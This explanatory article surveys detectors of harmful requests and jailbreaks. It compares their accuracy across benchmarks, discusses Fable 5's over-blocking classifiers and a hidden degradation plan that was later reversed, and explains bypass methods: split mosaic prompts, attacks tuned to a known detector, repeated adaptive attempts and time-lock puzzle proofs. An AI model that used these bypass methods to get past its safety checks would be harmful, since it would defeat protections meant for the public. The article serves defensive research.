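*B* = ¼ · *D*(jailbreaks) + ¼ · *D*(plain) + ½ · (1 − *F*)

where each *D* is a detection rate and *F* is the share of plainly worded harmless prompts flagged. A detector that flags everything scores 0.5, as does one that flags nothing. The headings of the two detection columns in the paper's main table appear to be swapped, because the figures labelled as adversarial match its own averages for plain requests. The table below corrects this. The score is the same either way.

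| Detector | Kind | Plain harmful requests detected | Jailbreaks detected | Harmless prompts flagged | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | general model | 86.6% | 86.8% | 1.5% | 0.926 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | general model | 78.6% | 89.6% | 6.2% | 0.890 |
| DeepSeek V3 | general model | 76.4% | 60.5% | 0.7% | 0.839 |
| Mistral Large | general model | 87.0% | 64.4% | 10.6% | 0.825 |
| NeMo | product | 86.2% | 79.5% | 18.9% | 0.820 |
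| Lakera Guard | product | 66.5% | 77.8% | 10.1% | 0.810 |
| LLM Guard | product | 0.2% | 79.9% | 0.0% | 0.700 |
| Prompt Guard | product | 4.9% | 54.5% | 0.6% | 0.646 |

LLM Guard detected 80% of the jailbreaks but almost none of the harmful requests when they were asked openly, so it must have been recognising the disguises rather than the harm. LLM Guard and Prompt Guard are jailbreak detectors, and undisguised harmful requests are outside their purpose. The test included these requests anyway because a real filter has to deal with both kinds of prompt.

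The researchers called their result the "bitter lesson" of misuse detection, after the observation that general methods that use more computation tend to beat specialised ones. But the gap between the weakest general model and the best product, NVIDIA's NeMo, was 0.005, far smaller than the margins of error. NeMo was itself a general model (GPT-3.5) with an elaborate prompt. GPT-4 may also have had a small advantage because it helped to label the test prompts.

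The 2025 study included only one classifier trained to recognise harmful content in general, Llama Guard 4, and tested it only on plain requests. Llama Guard 4 detected about 63% of them, fewer than any of the six general models did.

### The 2026 comparison

Waibl and colleagues tested 33 systems from 17 developers. Their plain test had 1,100 harmful requests in 11 categories and 300 harmless ones. The jailbreak test used 19,049 prompts from four collections, including 1,945 harmless requests in jailbreak-like disguises. In one collection, they applied the same disguises to harmful and harmless requests, which helps show whether a detector responds to the request or the disguise.

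In the first run, Ministral 3B had a suspiciously high detection rate of 97%. A Mistral model from the same family had written some of the harmful requests. When the researchers had another model paraphrase the machine-written requests, Ministral's rate fell to 94%, while the other detectors' scores barely changed. Ministral had probably been responding in part to the Mistral model's writing style.

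The table shows some of the final results. A dash means that the researchers did not run the test.

| Detector | Kind | Plain harmful requests detected | Plain harmless requests flagged | Jailbreaks detected | Disguised harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | harm classifier | 94.9% | 0.0% | – | – |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | harm classifier | 92.7% | 0.7% | – | – |
| Llama Guard 4 | harm classifier | 70.4% | 2.0% | – | – |
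| gpt-oss-120b | general model | 93.5% | 0.3% | 88.2% | 14.7% |
| Ministral 3B | general model | 92.9% | 1.7% | 74.4% | 29.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | general model | 89.5% | 0.3% | 90.5% | 15.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | general model | 74.0% | 0.0% | 77.7% | 14.4% |
| Lakera Guard | both tasks | 89.6% | 20.3% | 95.3% | 81.9% |
| PIGuard | jailbreak detector | – | – | 72.7% | 58.5% |

On plain requests, the best harm classifiers and the best general models were about equally accurate. Qwen3Guard's lead depends on counting its "controversial" label as harmful. Otherwise, the larger version would have detected only 82.3% of harmful prompts. The test is also too small to show whether any of these detectors is accurate enough for a busy service. A detector that flagged none of 300 harmless prompts could still have a false-positive rate as high as 1.3%, and at a rate of 1%, most flags would be wrong if harmful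 prompts were as rare as in the earlier example.

By group median, the specialised systems were about five times as fast on plain content, partly because many of them ran locally, with no network delay. Among systems reached over a network, they were still about three times as fast.

Price depended more on how the operator ran the model. The larger Qwen3Guard cost about 13 cents to check a thousand plain requests one at a time, but less than half a cent to check them in large batches. The open model gpt-oss-120b cost about 6 cents through a commercial service, and GPT-5.2 cost about 49 cents. On the jailbreak and prompt-injection sets, GPT-5.2 cost $1.05 per thousand prompts, 16 times as much as PIGuard, while gpt-oss-120b cost about twice as much as PIGuard.

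The general models' results also depend on how the question is worded. The researchers tried two longer questions on four models before using a one-line question for all of them. One asked whether answering would go against usual policies, and the other added the list of harm categories. Either version raised the share of prompts that Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified correctly from 74.5% to 84.5%. GPT-5.2's share fell from 93.9% to 86.1% without the list and 89.8% with it. The table therefore understates how well Claude can classify plain requests.

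Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged 65% of harmful requests but 92% of harmful answers. The gap was widest for self-harm, where it flagged 38% of requests and 89% of answers. It may be reasonable to flag an answer that gives a lethal dose but not the message from someone in distress that prompted it, because that message could have received a helpful reply.

### Why the picture changed

Much of the apparent change probably comes from differences in which products were tested. The 2025 products were mainly jailbreak detectors, while the leaders on plain content in 2026 included language models trained to classify harm, such as Qwen3Guard, Granite Guardian and PolyGuard. Llama Guard 4 did poorly in both years, so specialised training doesn't guarantee a good result.

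The two studies had largely similar results on jailbreaks. In 2026, general models detected more jailbreaks than dedicated detectors designed to recognise attacks on three of the four collections, and raised fewer false alarms. But Waibl and colleagues ran each specialised product only on the task it was built for, so they didn't test Qwen3Guard or any similar classifier on jailbreaks. Their result therefore doesn't show that general models would outperform a classifier trained to recognise harm.

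The 2026 results also complicate the bitter lesson. Waibl and colleagues compared six pairs of related models. The newer or larger model flagged fewer harmless prompts in five pairs, but rarely caught more jailbreaks. For example, GPT-5.4 flagged 12.5% of disguised harmless requests, compared with 15.9% for GPT-5.2, but it also caught fewer jailbreaks (86.4% compared with 90.5%).

This doesn't necessarily contradict Anthropic's finding that self-assessment detects far more misuse as models get larger. Anthropic compared its models at the same false-positive rate, whereas Waibl and colleagues used yes-or-no verdicts with no adjustable threshold. GPT-5.4 may catch fewer jailbreaks only because it requires stronger evidence before it calls something harmful. With a threshold low enough to flag as many harmless requests as GPT-5.2, it might catch at least as many jailbreaks.

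### Recognising a disguise or the request inside it

The next table gives median results by type of disguise for the 14 general models and the five dedicated detectors. The harmless requests had the same disguises as the harmful ones.

| Disguise | General models: harmful detected | General models: harmless flagged | Dedicated detectors: harmful detected | Dedicated detectors: harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
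| Standard encodings | 91.4% | 2.1% | 54.7% | 43.0% |
| Less common languages | 80.2% | 0.0% | 16.6% | 8.1% |
| Structured data or invented policy files | 96.2% | 43.5% | 89.4% | 82.0% |
| Letters drawn with keyboard characters | 10.1% | 0.5% | 43.1% | 44.0% |
| Altered or broken-up words | 91.0% | 0.5% | 38.4% | 51.0% |
| Meaningless added text | 90.8% | 0.0% | 10.3% | 4.0% |
| Role-play, authority or hypotheticals | 85.9% | 16.8% | 70.5% | 70.0% |
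| After a series of ordinary questions | 91.7% | 0.5% | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| Among ordinary questions | 89.4% | 1.0% | 6.5% | 5.0% |

The dedicated detectors flagged harmful and harmless role-play at almost the same rate, so their verdicts contained little information about what the user wanted. They also missed nearly all the harmful requests placed among ordinary questions, probably because those prompts don't look like attacks.

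A general model can have the same problem despite a high detection rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 detected 99.5% of harmful encoded requests but flagged 91.9% of harmless ones. GPT-5.2 detected 93.9% of the harmful requests and flagged none of the harmless ones. GPT-5.2 probably decoded the text, whereas Claude seems to have flagged requests because they were encoded.

No detector could reliably classify requests drawn with keyboard characters. LLM Guard flagged all of them, harmful or harmless, while most general models flagged almost none. General models gave many false alarms when a harmless request was inside structured data or an invented policy. Some of these prompts contained text claiming to cancel the model's safety training, which is suspicious even when the request is harmless.

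Combining disguises barely affected how often general models detected harmful requests, but it made them flag harmless ones more often. In a collection built from ten harmful requests and one harmless request, the median detection rate was 85% with one disguise and 89% with three or more. The median false-positive rate rose from 3% to 23%. All the harmless prompts contained the same sentence, so these false-positive rates may not apply to other harmless requests.

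Whether these flags count as mistakes depends on the operator's purpose. Waibl and colleagues labelled harmless requests as harmless even inside a jailbreak, but an operator might not mind blocking them, since innocent users have little reason to write jailbreaks. PIGuard, for example, flagged 58.5% of harmless requests in jailbreak-like disguises, but only 0.3% of the harmless prompts in two test sets for prompt injection (hidden instructions meant to take control of a model), so it might cause few problems in ordinary use. The same argument doesn't apply to Lakera Guard, which flagged a fifth of the harmless requests even when they were plainly worded.

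Dedicated detectors also did better than general models on the one collection of jailbreaks that people had shared online. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 detected 93% of these, compared with 84% for GPT-5.2. Widely circulated jailbreaks tend to resemble one another, so a detector can be useful against them if it recognises their style. Neither comparison included attackers who revise their prompts in response to the detector.

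### Harmless requests that look dangerous

The harmless prompts in the 2026 plain test were deliberately unambiguous, and the 2025 score excluded borderline prompts. These choices avoid disputes about labels but leave out many of the cases where a real detector is most likely to make mistakes.

Some of the hardest cases come from computer security, where attackers and defenders use the same skills. In July 2026, Anthropic published a list that divides security requests to Fable 5 into four groups.

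| Group | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | ransomware, hiding malware from security software | block |
| High-risk dual use | penetration testing, developing exploits | block until the company can better verify users |
| Low-risk dual use | scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign | writing secure code, debugging, analysing logs | allow |

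A penetration tester, whom a company pays to break into its systems, may send exactly the same request as a criminal hacker. Anthropic says the difference lies in who is doing the work and with what authorisation, which the classifier may be unable to confirm. More training examples can't supply this information.

Requests to find software flaws are also hard to classify. Anthropic wants to block Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models can't find, but allow it to find easier ones. A user who pastes in code and asks for a security review may not know which kind it contains. The wording of the request doesn't show this either, so the classifier has to assess the code or wait for Fable 5's answer.

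Quoted material can also trigger a false alarm. Anthropic counts analyzing how malware works as benign, but debugging it as prohibited. If two users paste in the same malicious program, and one asks what it does while the other asks why it doesn't run, the detector has only that short question to distinguish the two requests. Similar problems arise when a teacher asks how to respond to a threatening message that a pupil received, or a journalist asks for a translation of extremist propaganda.

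Fiction poses the opposite problem, because the story may look dangerous while the request inside it is harmless. Among general models, GPT-5-mini flagged 7% of harmless requests inside role-play scenarios and Ministral 3B flagged 82%. These scenarios imitated jailbreaks, so a novelist's ordinary prompts should trigger fewer flags.

In biology, harmless and dangerous work can involve the same materials. Anthropic's example is captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A question about those components could come from a pharmacology student or a poisoner. Shortly after Fable 5's release, its safeguards flagged even the basic question "What is protein?", according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*.

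### Fable 5's safety margin

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. It uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5. Because of Mythos 5's hacking ability, Anthropic gave it only to selected partners for defensive security work. Fable 5 has stronger safeguards, including classifiers that screen for dangerous requests and answers. At launch, the system sent flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8, an older, less capable model.

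According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to flag some requests that it knew were probably harmless. It calls this range of requests a safety margin and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, so a request had to look clearly safe to get through.

A simple calculation shows why a company might choose this. Suppose a request has a probability *p* of being harmful, a missed harmful request does damage *M*, and a false alarm does damage *F*. The expected damage is *p* · *M* from allowing the request and (1 − *p*) · *F* from blocking it. Blocking does less damage on average when

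*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the operator should block any request that is more likely to be harmful than not. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad, it should block any request with more than about a 0.1% chance of being harmful. A request at that threshold is harmless about 999 times out of 1,000, so the operator would knowingly block many innocent users. Sending flagged requests to an older model instead of blocking them makes false alarms less harmful, because the user still gets an answer, and this justifies an even lower threshold.

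Anthropic's other main argument was that waiting for more precise biology classifiers would have delayed general access to Fable 5 by weeks or months. With a very broad classifier, it could release the model to people working in other fields while it improved the safeguards.

### How many people the margin affected

Anthropic's redeployment post doesn't include the share of sessions the classifiers interrupted. Independent tests of the model's abilities give some indication, although their tasks are harder and more technical than most people's questions. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports results from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long tasks. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself and 17.6% of those on which the safeguards diverted responses to Opus 4.8, for 22.0% overall. These figures imply that the safeguards affected roughly 15% of the tasks.

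The safeguards had a much larger effect on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, where Fable 5's accuracy fell from 93.2% to 55.6%. Opus 4.8 could presumably have answered many of the diverted questions, so the lower figure may count blocked questions as wrong. If it does, and if the blocked questions were about as hard as the rest, the safeguards blocked about 40% of the test. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, another version of the article, shows a fallback rate of 100% on the ProgramBench test.

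These diversions also made it hard for outsiders to check what the new model could do, because a score with the safeguards active partly measures Opus 4.8, and turning them off means testing a model the public can't use.

Security professionals complained that the classifiers were blocking ordinary work. Matt Suiche, a security researcher, told TechCrunch that asking for secure code was enough to trigger a switch to the older model (*Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable*, 2026). He thought the filter was "keyword based". Anthropic describes its classifiers as AI systems, but a classifier with a very low threshold could easily behave like a keyword filter, because a word such as "exploit" or "vulnerability" may raise the score enough to cause a flag. Anthropic lists writing secure code as a benign use, so these flags were mistakes even by its own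 standard. Suiche still called the early over-blocking understandable, AIChief reported.

Another complaint concerned Anthropic's plan to lower the quality of Fable 5's answers, without telling the user, when a prompt seemed aimed at developing advanced language models. AI researchers objected strongly. A user whom such a hidden safeguard flags by mistake has no reason to report an error and may conclude that the model is bad at the task. Anthropic reversed the decision within about a day and made the fallback visible. It apologised in a statement to Fortune (2026), but warned that false positives might increase while it refined the classifiers.

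### The bypass and the new classifier

Critics also questioned whether the restrictions worked. Soon after the release, researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (Schneier on Security, 2026) noted that the restriction against creating cyberattacks had failed within days. On June 12, the US government placed export controls on the model. According to CyberScoop, the government reasoned that if researchers in the United States could jailbreak it, foreign adversaries could too. Anthropic could not verify users' nationalities, so it suspended access for everyone.

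Anthropic argued that its safety margin had worked as intended, because the attackers had got past the outer boundary without reaching anything uniquely dangerous. It found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Before the launch, outside testers had failed to find a universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, according to the company's statement in ITPro.

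The comparison with weaker models is good evidence that this bypass did little harm, but it also weakens the case for blocking such requests. If an attacker can get the same help elsewhere, the damage *M* from answering is small, and the calculation above no longer favours a very low threshold. Blocking these requests then makes sense mainly as a buffer, in case the classifier can't reliably separate them from more dangerous ones. The size of the buffer needed depends on how often the classifier confuses the two, which Anthropic's post doesn't report.

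The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a classifier trained to block the technique in Amazon's report. Anthropic said that the classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, and that government researchers who tested the old and new safeguards considered them extraordinarily strong. The 99% figure doesn't measure resistance to new techniques.

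Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but didn't say how much more often. Both activities are on its list of benign uses. *Ждали прорыва — получили цензуру. «Восставшая из пепла» Claude Fable 5 разочаровала пользователей* (Antipov, 2026) reported within days that programmers were complaining about blocked requests that posed no real threat. Anthropic had accepted that many programmers would have harmless requests flagged to stop a technique that, by the company's own account, gave attackers nothing new. Restoring access to a model that nobody could use was a strong reason to accept those errors, at least temporarily.

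Later changes reduced over-blocking in some areas. The biology classifier Anthropic retrained in August diverted far fewer requests, and *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that security requests trigger a fallback less often on Claude Opus 5 than on Fable 5. Anthropic said it had verified that the new biology classifier still generally flagged dangerous content, but it didn't publish detection rates for the old and new versions. Without those rates, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from recognizing harmless requests more accurately and how much from accepting more risk.

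Fable 5 still diverted requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design after that update, which made it unsuitable for professional drug development. Anthropic has started to verify the identity of people who do this work instead of relying on the classifier alone. Its Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved professionals access to several Claude models with less restrictive biology safeguards.

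## How detectors are bypassed

A successful jailbreak must get the target model to interpret and answer the request while keeping the detector's score for the exchange below its threshold. Most bypasses exploit a difference between the two systems, such as by disguising the request in a form that only the target model can decode, but some exploit a weakness that both systems share.

### Where detectors are weak

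A small classifier may not be able to read everything the target model can, and it may also have less time. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) describes filters as making fast decisions from fairly shallow analysis, while the target model can reason at length before it answers. A request that takes many steps to work out can therefore get past a detector that would have recognised it with more time.

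Attackers can also split a harmful request into pieces. If all the pieces are in one conversation, a detector that reads the whole conversation may connect them. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) describes a harder case, called a mosaic prompt, in which the user asks for each piece in a separate conversation. In the detective-novel example, the user might ask in one conversation who had a key to the library, in another who was left-handed, and in a third who stood to inherit. Each answer would be harmless in a discussion of the book, but together they identify the culprit. Reviewing all of an account's conversations together may reveal the pattern, unless the user spreads the questions over several accounts.

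To use this method, a person has to know which pieces to ask for and how they fit together. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the threat. The method should be hardest for people without expertise, the group that Anthropic's classifiers are mainly meant to stop.

A false story can mislead both the target model and the detector. Self-checks are especially vulnerable to this. For example, GPT-4 failed to flag some of the rewritten requests that it had already failed to refuse.

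The software around a detector can fail too. Cunningham and colleagues found during development that infrastructure bugs could act as effective jailbreaks. Even a very accurate classifier can miss a jailbreak if a configuration error stops it from receiving part of the conversation, so they recommend testing the complete system as well as the classifier.

Finally, an attacker can treat each block as feedback, reword the prompt, and try again. Most published detection rates don't account for this because they are measured on fixed collections of jailbreaks, written without knowledge of the detector.

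### An attacker who knows the detector

Free Jailbreak Detection flags a prompt when the target model has low confidence in the first token of its reply. Chen and colleagues attacked this detector, which they had developed, with an automated search that took it into account. The AUCs in the table, with Vicuna 7B as the target model, show how much an attacker's knowledge of the detector can matter.

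| Attack | AUC |
|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 0.80 |
| Cipher | 0.86 |
| Hand-written, competing objectives | 0.80 |
| Hand-written, mismatched generalisation | 0.79 |
| Informed attack, prepared on Vicuna itself | 0.48 |
| Informed attack, prepared on Llama 2 | 0.90 |
| Informed attack, prepared on Guanaco | 0.89 |

An AUC of 0.48 is no better than guessing. The detector probably fails because text that succeeds against the target model also tends to make the prompt look harmless. The attacker searches for text that makes a compliant opening more likely, which raises the model's confidence in the first token, and the detector treats high confidence as a sign of a harmless prompt.

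The same kind of attack was easy to detect when the attacker had prepared it on a different model. Chen and colleagues regard this as the more practical scenario and suggest hiding the detection method from attackers. Secrecy offers some protection to a company that keeps its model private, but much less to an operator who uses a public model with a published detector, because an attacker can download both and practise without sending the operator any prompts.

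### Ten attempts against a layered defence

An attacker can adapt without access to the model's internals. Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026) used another language model as the attacker in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*. It wrote a prompt, received the target model's reply and a verdict on whether the attempt had worked, then revised the prompt, with up to ten attempts for each harmful request.

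One study used two small open models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to test defences that require no training. The study's own defence first used a classifier to score each prompt for risk, then gave extra protection only to the prompts it flagged, so that ordinary users would be unaffected. But the classifier passed 116 of 300 harmful requests as safe, and these accounted for 73% of the successful attacks. Requests it passed were more than four times as likely to succeed as those it flagged.

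The researchers removed this gate and applied the protection to every request. The final defence marks the user's text as data rather than instructions, a technique called spotlighting, and adds a reminder to be safe. After the target model answers, a fresh instance of the same model reviews the answer without seeing the prompt, and substitutes a refusal if it judges the answer harmful.

The table compares attack success rates on a fixed set of 300 prompts with the rates when the attacker had up to ten attempts at each of the same requests.

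| Defence | Qwen, fixed prompts | Qwen, ten attempts | Llama, fixed prompts | Llama, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| Self-reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% |
| Spotlighting | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% |
| Layered defence | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% |

The layered defence failed least often throughout, although its lead over the self-reminder on Llama under repeated attack was small enough to be due to chance. The fixed test was also a poor guide to which simpler defence was better. On Llama, spotlighting and the self-reminder seemed equally good in that test, but spotlighting failed almost twice as often as the self-reminder when the attacker could try again. Bayoumi and colleagues suggest that a persistent attacker can argue the model out of treating the prompt as data, whereas a plain statement of a safety obligation leaves less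 to argue with.

Simple persistence could explain most of the rise. If each attempt had an independent 9.7% chance of success, ten attempts would succeed at least once with probability

1 − (1 − 0.097)^10 ≈ 0.64

The observed rate on Qwen was lower, at 45%, probably because some requests are much harder to jailbreak than others. A defence that stops nine attempts in ten may therefore stop only about half of the people who try ten times.

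The researchers tested this explanation by hiding the replies from the attacker, which learned only that each attempt had failed. Out of 100 requests to Qwen with the layered defence, the attacker succeeded on 41 without the replies and 48 with them, compared with 11 in the fixed test. The difference between 41 and 48 could easily be chance. Knowing that an attempt failed may be all the information an attacker needs, which fits the explanation given for why Anthropic's self-assessment did poorly at blocking attacks. If so, vaguer refusal messages would do little good, and an operator would gain more by limiting attempts or suspending accounts after repeated flags.

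### What the self-review contributed

Reviewing the answer helped more than adding another instruction to the prompt. On Qwen's fixed test, spotlighting alone let through 20.3% of attacks, spotlighting with a reminder let through 18.3%, and adding the review reduced this to 9.7%. The review caught about half of the harmful answers that reached it. On Llama it caught about a third, though the sample was small (6 of 18). Phute and colleagues reported detection rates of at least 96% for a similar check, but they tested it on answers that were much more obviously harmful.

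Bayoumi and colleagues attribute the instructions' limited benefit to the fact that both spotlighting and the self-reminder depend on the model obeying the operator's text over the attacker's. Under repeated attack on Qwen, the self-reminder failed on 73% of the requests that beat spotlighting, compared with about 44% of those that spotlighting stopped and 60% of all requests. The two defences therefore tend to fail on the same requests.

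The layered defence held up much better on Llama than on Qwen, probably more because Llama followed the safety instructions than because it judged its own answers well. The researchers point out that a self-check is limited by the model's own judgement, but Llama's review caught no larger a share of harmful answers than Qwen's in the fixed test. Llama also resisted repeated attacks well with only a self-reminder.

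The protection also increased false refusals. On the harmless half of XSTest, whose questions are written to sound dangerous, refusals rose from 9.6% to 19.6% on Qwen and from 8.0% to 25.6% on Llama. The review caused only 16 of the 49 false refusals on Qwen and 4 of the 64 on Llama. Most of the rest came from the instructions in the prompt, so an operator might get a better trade-off by using the review alone. The researchers did not test that setup under repeated attack.

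### Ready-made classifiers under repeated attack

Auxiliary classifiers can also fail against persistent attackers. In *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs*, Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025) added Llama Guard 3 and OpenAI's moderation tool to Llama 3.1 8B in separate tests. The OpenAI tool checked the prompt and the answer separately, while Llama Guard checked them together. GPT-4.1 mini wrote and revised the attacks, making up to 45 attempts at each of 100 harmful requests. The attacks succeeded on 88% of the requests with no added defence and on more than half with either classifier. The OpenAI tool also caused the model to refuse many more harmless XSTest questions.

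Some of these misses may reflect different policies, since the classifiers' makers and the researchers who tested them didn't necessarily forbid the same things. But the results of the researchers' own method suggest that many of the disguises were not especially hard to interpret. They trained models to state a request's purpose before responding, using only 100 disguised harmful requests and a larger number of ordinary ones. This cut the same attack's success rate on Llama to 19%. When they gave the resulting statements of purpose to the original Llama and GPT-4.1 mini, those models resisted most of the attacks that had previously worked, so they could apparently recognise the harm once the request's real purpose was pointed out.

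Yeo and colleagues trained the model to state a request's purpose without labelling the request as harmful or harmless, because a wrong label could cause a false refusal. They suggest using a classifier to decide when a request needs this extra analysis, which would make the method the second stage of a cascade. The first stage would need to be more sensitive than the risk gate in the layered defence.

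### Anthropic's production system

Stronger evidence supports Anthropic's combination of a probe and a classifier. Cunningham and colleagues gave paid attackers sample questions with the marking criteria and offered them up to $35,000. The attackers found only one high-risk vulnerability, which took them 30 hours, and no strategy that worked on all eight test questions.

These results aren't directly comparable with the rates for the small open models. Bayoumi and colleagues counted a success whenever one request drew a harmful answer, while Anthropic's test counted a high-risk vulnerability only if it worked on most of the questions. Anthropic's classifiers also cover only a few subjects.

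Finding no universal jailbreak is also weaker evidence of improvement than it sounds. If the production system had been no stronger than the older pair of classifiers, there would still have been about a one-in-three chance that attackers found none.

No attacker in the bounty programme for the two-stage cascade, which preceded the production system, found a strategy that got answers to all eight questions. But Cunningham and colleagues report that expert attackers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools. They report no such break of the production system, but the earlier case shows that even a large bounty programme can miss jailbreaks that better-equipped attackers will find.

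Outside these tests by defenders, researchers have also broken many published defences by adapting their attacks to them.

### The argument that some harmful text must get through

Better classifiers might fix many of these weaknesses. Two theoretical papers argue that some will remain however good the classifier is. Glukhov and colleagues begin with filters that read only the answer. Their argument has three premises:

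- A harmful text remains harmful in any disguise that its reader can undo.
- The target model can apply whatever reversible disguise the user specifies.
- The filter doesn't know which disguises the user can undo.

Under these premises, any harmless-looking answer could encode a harmful one, like the weather forecast that revealed the culprit in the detective novel. Since the filter can't rule this out for any answer, it must either block all answers or allow them all.

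The first premise is hard to dispute, and the third describes many real output filters. The second is an idealisation, because models make mistakes when they transform text, though software tools reduce these. The proof also allows disguises that turn a particular harmful answer into a particular harmless one. A user who doesn't yet know the harmful answer could rarely devise such a disguise. The result is therefore much stronger as a statement about what a filter can guarantee than as a prediction of how often it will fail.

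Glukhov and colleagues also apply Rice's theorem, a 1953 result that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property. A filter therefore can't correctly judge every program that a prompt or answer might contain. They acknowledge that, strictly, the theorem concerns idealised computers with unlimited memory. A filter can also block programs it can't judge, but this causes more false alarms.

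### Why speed matters

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, consider filters that read the prompt. Their main theorem depends on four premises:

- The filter runs much faster than the target model.
- Harmless prompts vary widely, and the filter must accept nearly all of them.
- Time-lock puzzles exist, which are quick to create but slow to solve.
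- The target model looks for such a puzzle in its prompt, solves it and obeys the instruction locked inside.

The puzzle in their proof asks for the value of

*f*(*n*, *r*) = *r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*

where *n* is the product of two secret prime numbers, *p* and *q*, and "mod *n*" means the remainder after division by *n*. Someone who doesn't know the primes has to square *r* again and again, *t* times in all, taking the remainder each time. Every step needs the result of the one before, so using more computers doesn't help. The puzzle's creator, who knows the primes, can first replace the exponent 2^*t* with its remainder after division by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1).

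For example, let *p* = 3, *q* = 11, *r* = 2 and *t* = 10. The exponent is 2^10 = 1,024, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 20. The creator therefore only has to compute 2^4 = 16. Everyone else has to square ten times to reach the same answer. With very large primes and a *t* in the billions, the creator would still finish almost at once, while everyone else would have to wait.

One proof locks a harmful instruction with a puzzle whose solution is the key. A program that writes harmless prompts makes many random choices between words. The proof uses the puzzle and the locked instruction to make those choices instead, and because both look random, the resulting prompt looks like any other harmless one. The target model has time to solve the puzzle, but a filter that runs much faster doesn't, so it can't tell the prompt from the harmless prompts it has to accept.

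The premise about speed is realistic, since operators choose small classifiers to save time and compute. The premise about the target model is weaker. No ordinary chatbot is known to search its prompts for time-lock puzzles, and Ball and colleagues accept that their model's behaviour may be contrived. They prove that there are models no fast prompt filter can protect, but this doesn't mean that every filter weaker than its model must miss harmful prompts. How many a real filter misses still has to be measured.

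They reply that weaknesses which first looked artificial have often led to real attacks in cryptography. In 2016, a thief used one such weakness to take more than $60 million from a system built on the Ethereum blockchain. The comparison is a good reason not to treat a filter as a guarantee. A reasoning model that pieces together a scattered request is also a mild, natural version of the model in the proof, because it does work that a small classifier can't do in the time available.

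Two further theorems cover much more powerful filters, but they assume that the target model holds a secret key the filter lacks. These theorems matter mainly when the operator suspects that someone has tampered with the model or that the model is cooperating with attackers.

### Judging the answer as well

A checker that reads both the prompt and the answer has a second chance to detect a jailbreak if it misunderstood the prompt, and the prompt may contain the key to decoding a disguised answer. Glukhov and colleagues accept that their strict result doesn't apply to checkers that read both, although a harmful task split across separate conversations would still get past them.

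Ball and colleagues prove another theorem about filters that read both the prompt and the answer, and it holds even if the filter runs for longer than the target model. However, the theorem assumes a kind of harm that neither the model nor the filter can directly measure. One of their examples is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients. They note that output filtering is trivial when harm is easy to recognise. A person who uses a jailbreak to get instructions needs an answer they can understand and follow, so a capable checker that reads the same conversation should usually understand it too.

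Checking the answer therefore seems to address the theoretical objection for most jailbreaks, though not when the harm appears only in an action's distant consequences. The checker must still be able to recognise harmful content. Self-review on Qwen missed about half of the harmful answers, even though it checked complete answers.

### Using a checker as capable as the model

The main theorem also fails if the checker has as much time and ability as the target model, as in a self-check, because the checker can then solve the same puzzle. Ball and colleagues object that an operator with a trustworthy checker of equal ability could use it to answer users directly, and that an untrustworthy checker would need its own checker.

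This objection is strongest when the operator distrusts the target model, but jailbreak detection usually deals with a model that behaves well with most users and that a few can manipulate. A self-check can be useful there, because a prompt that manipulates the model's answer won't always manipulate its self-check too.

The theorem also doesn't apply to probes, for a different reason. It covers external filters without access to the model's internals, while a probe reads activations from a model that may already have decoded the request. Ball and colleagues conclude that judgement can't be separated from intelligence. Probes and self-assessments keep the two partly together, though neither is guaranteed to work. Being as capable as the model helps a checker decode a disguised request but doesn't stop it from accepting a false story.

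### What a disguise costs the attacker

A jailbreak that gets past every check may still be of little use if its disguise makes the model's answer worse. Cunningham and colleagues measured this loss in accuracy with two attacks that had worked against their older classifiers. Both attacks scattered the request and disguised the answer. They reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on the GPQA Diamond science test from 74.2% to 49% and 32.3%. Guessing among the four options would score 25%, so the attacks removed about half and about 85% of the model's advantage over guessing, respectively.

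*The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) found that jailbreaks reduced models' accuracy on school mathematics problems by up to 91%, but the size of the loss varied greatly. It had no clear relation to how often a jailbreak worked, so attackers didn't have to accept worse answers to get a higher success rate. More capable models lost as much accuracy as less capable ones, which suggested that the loss might persist as models improve.

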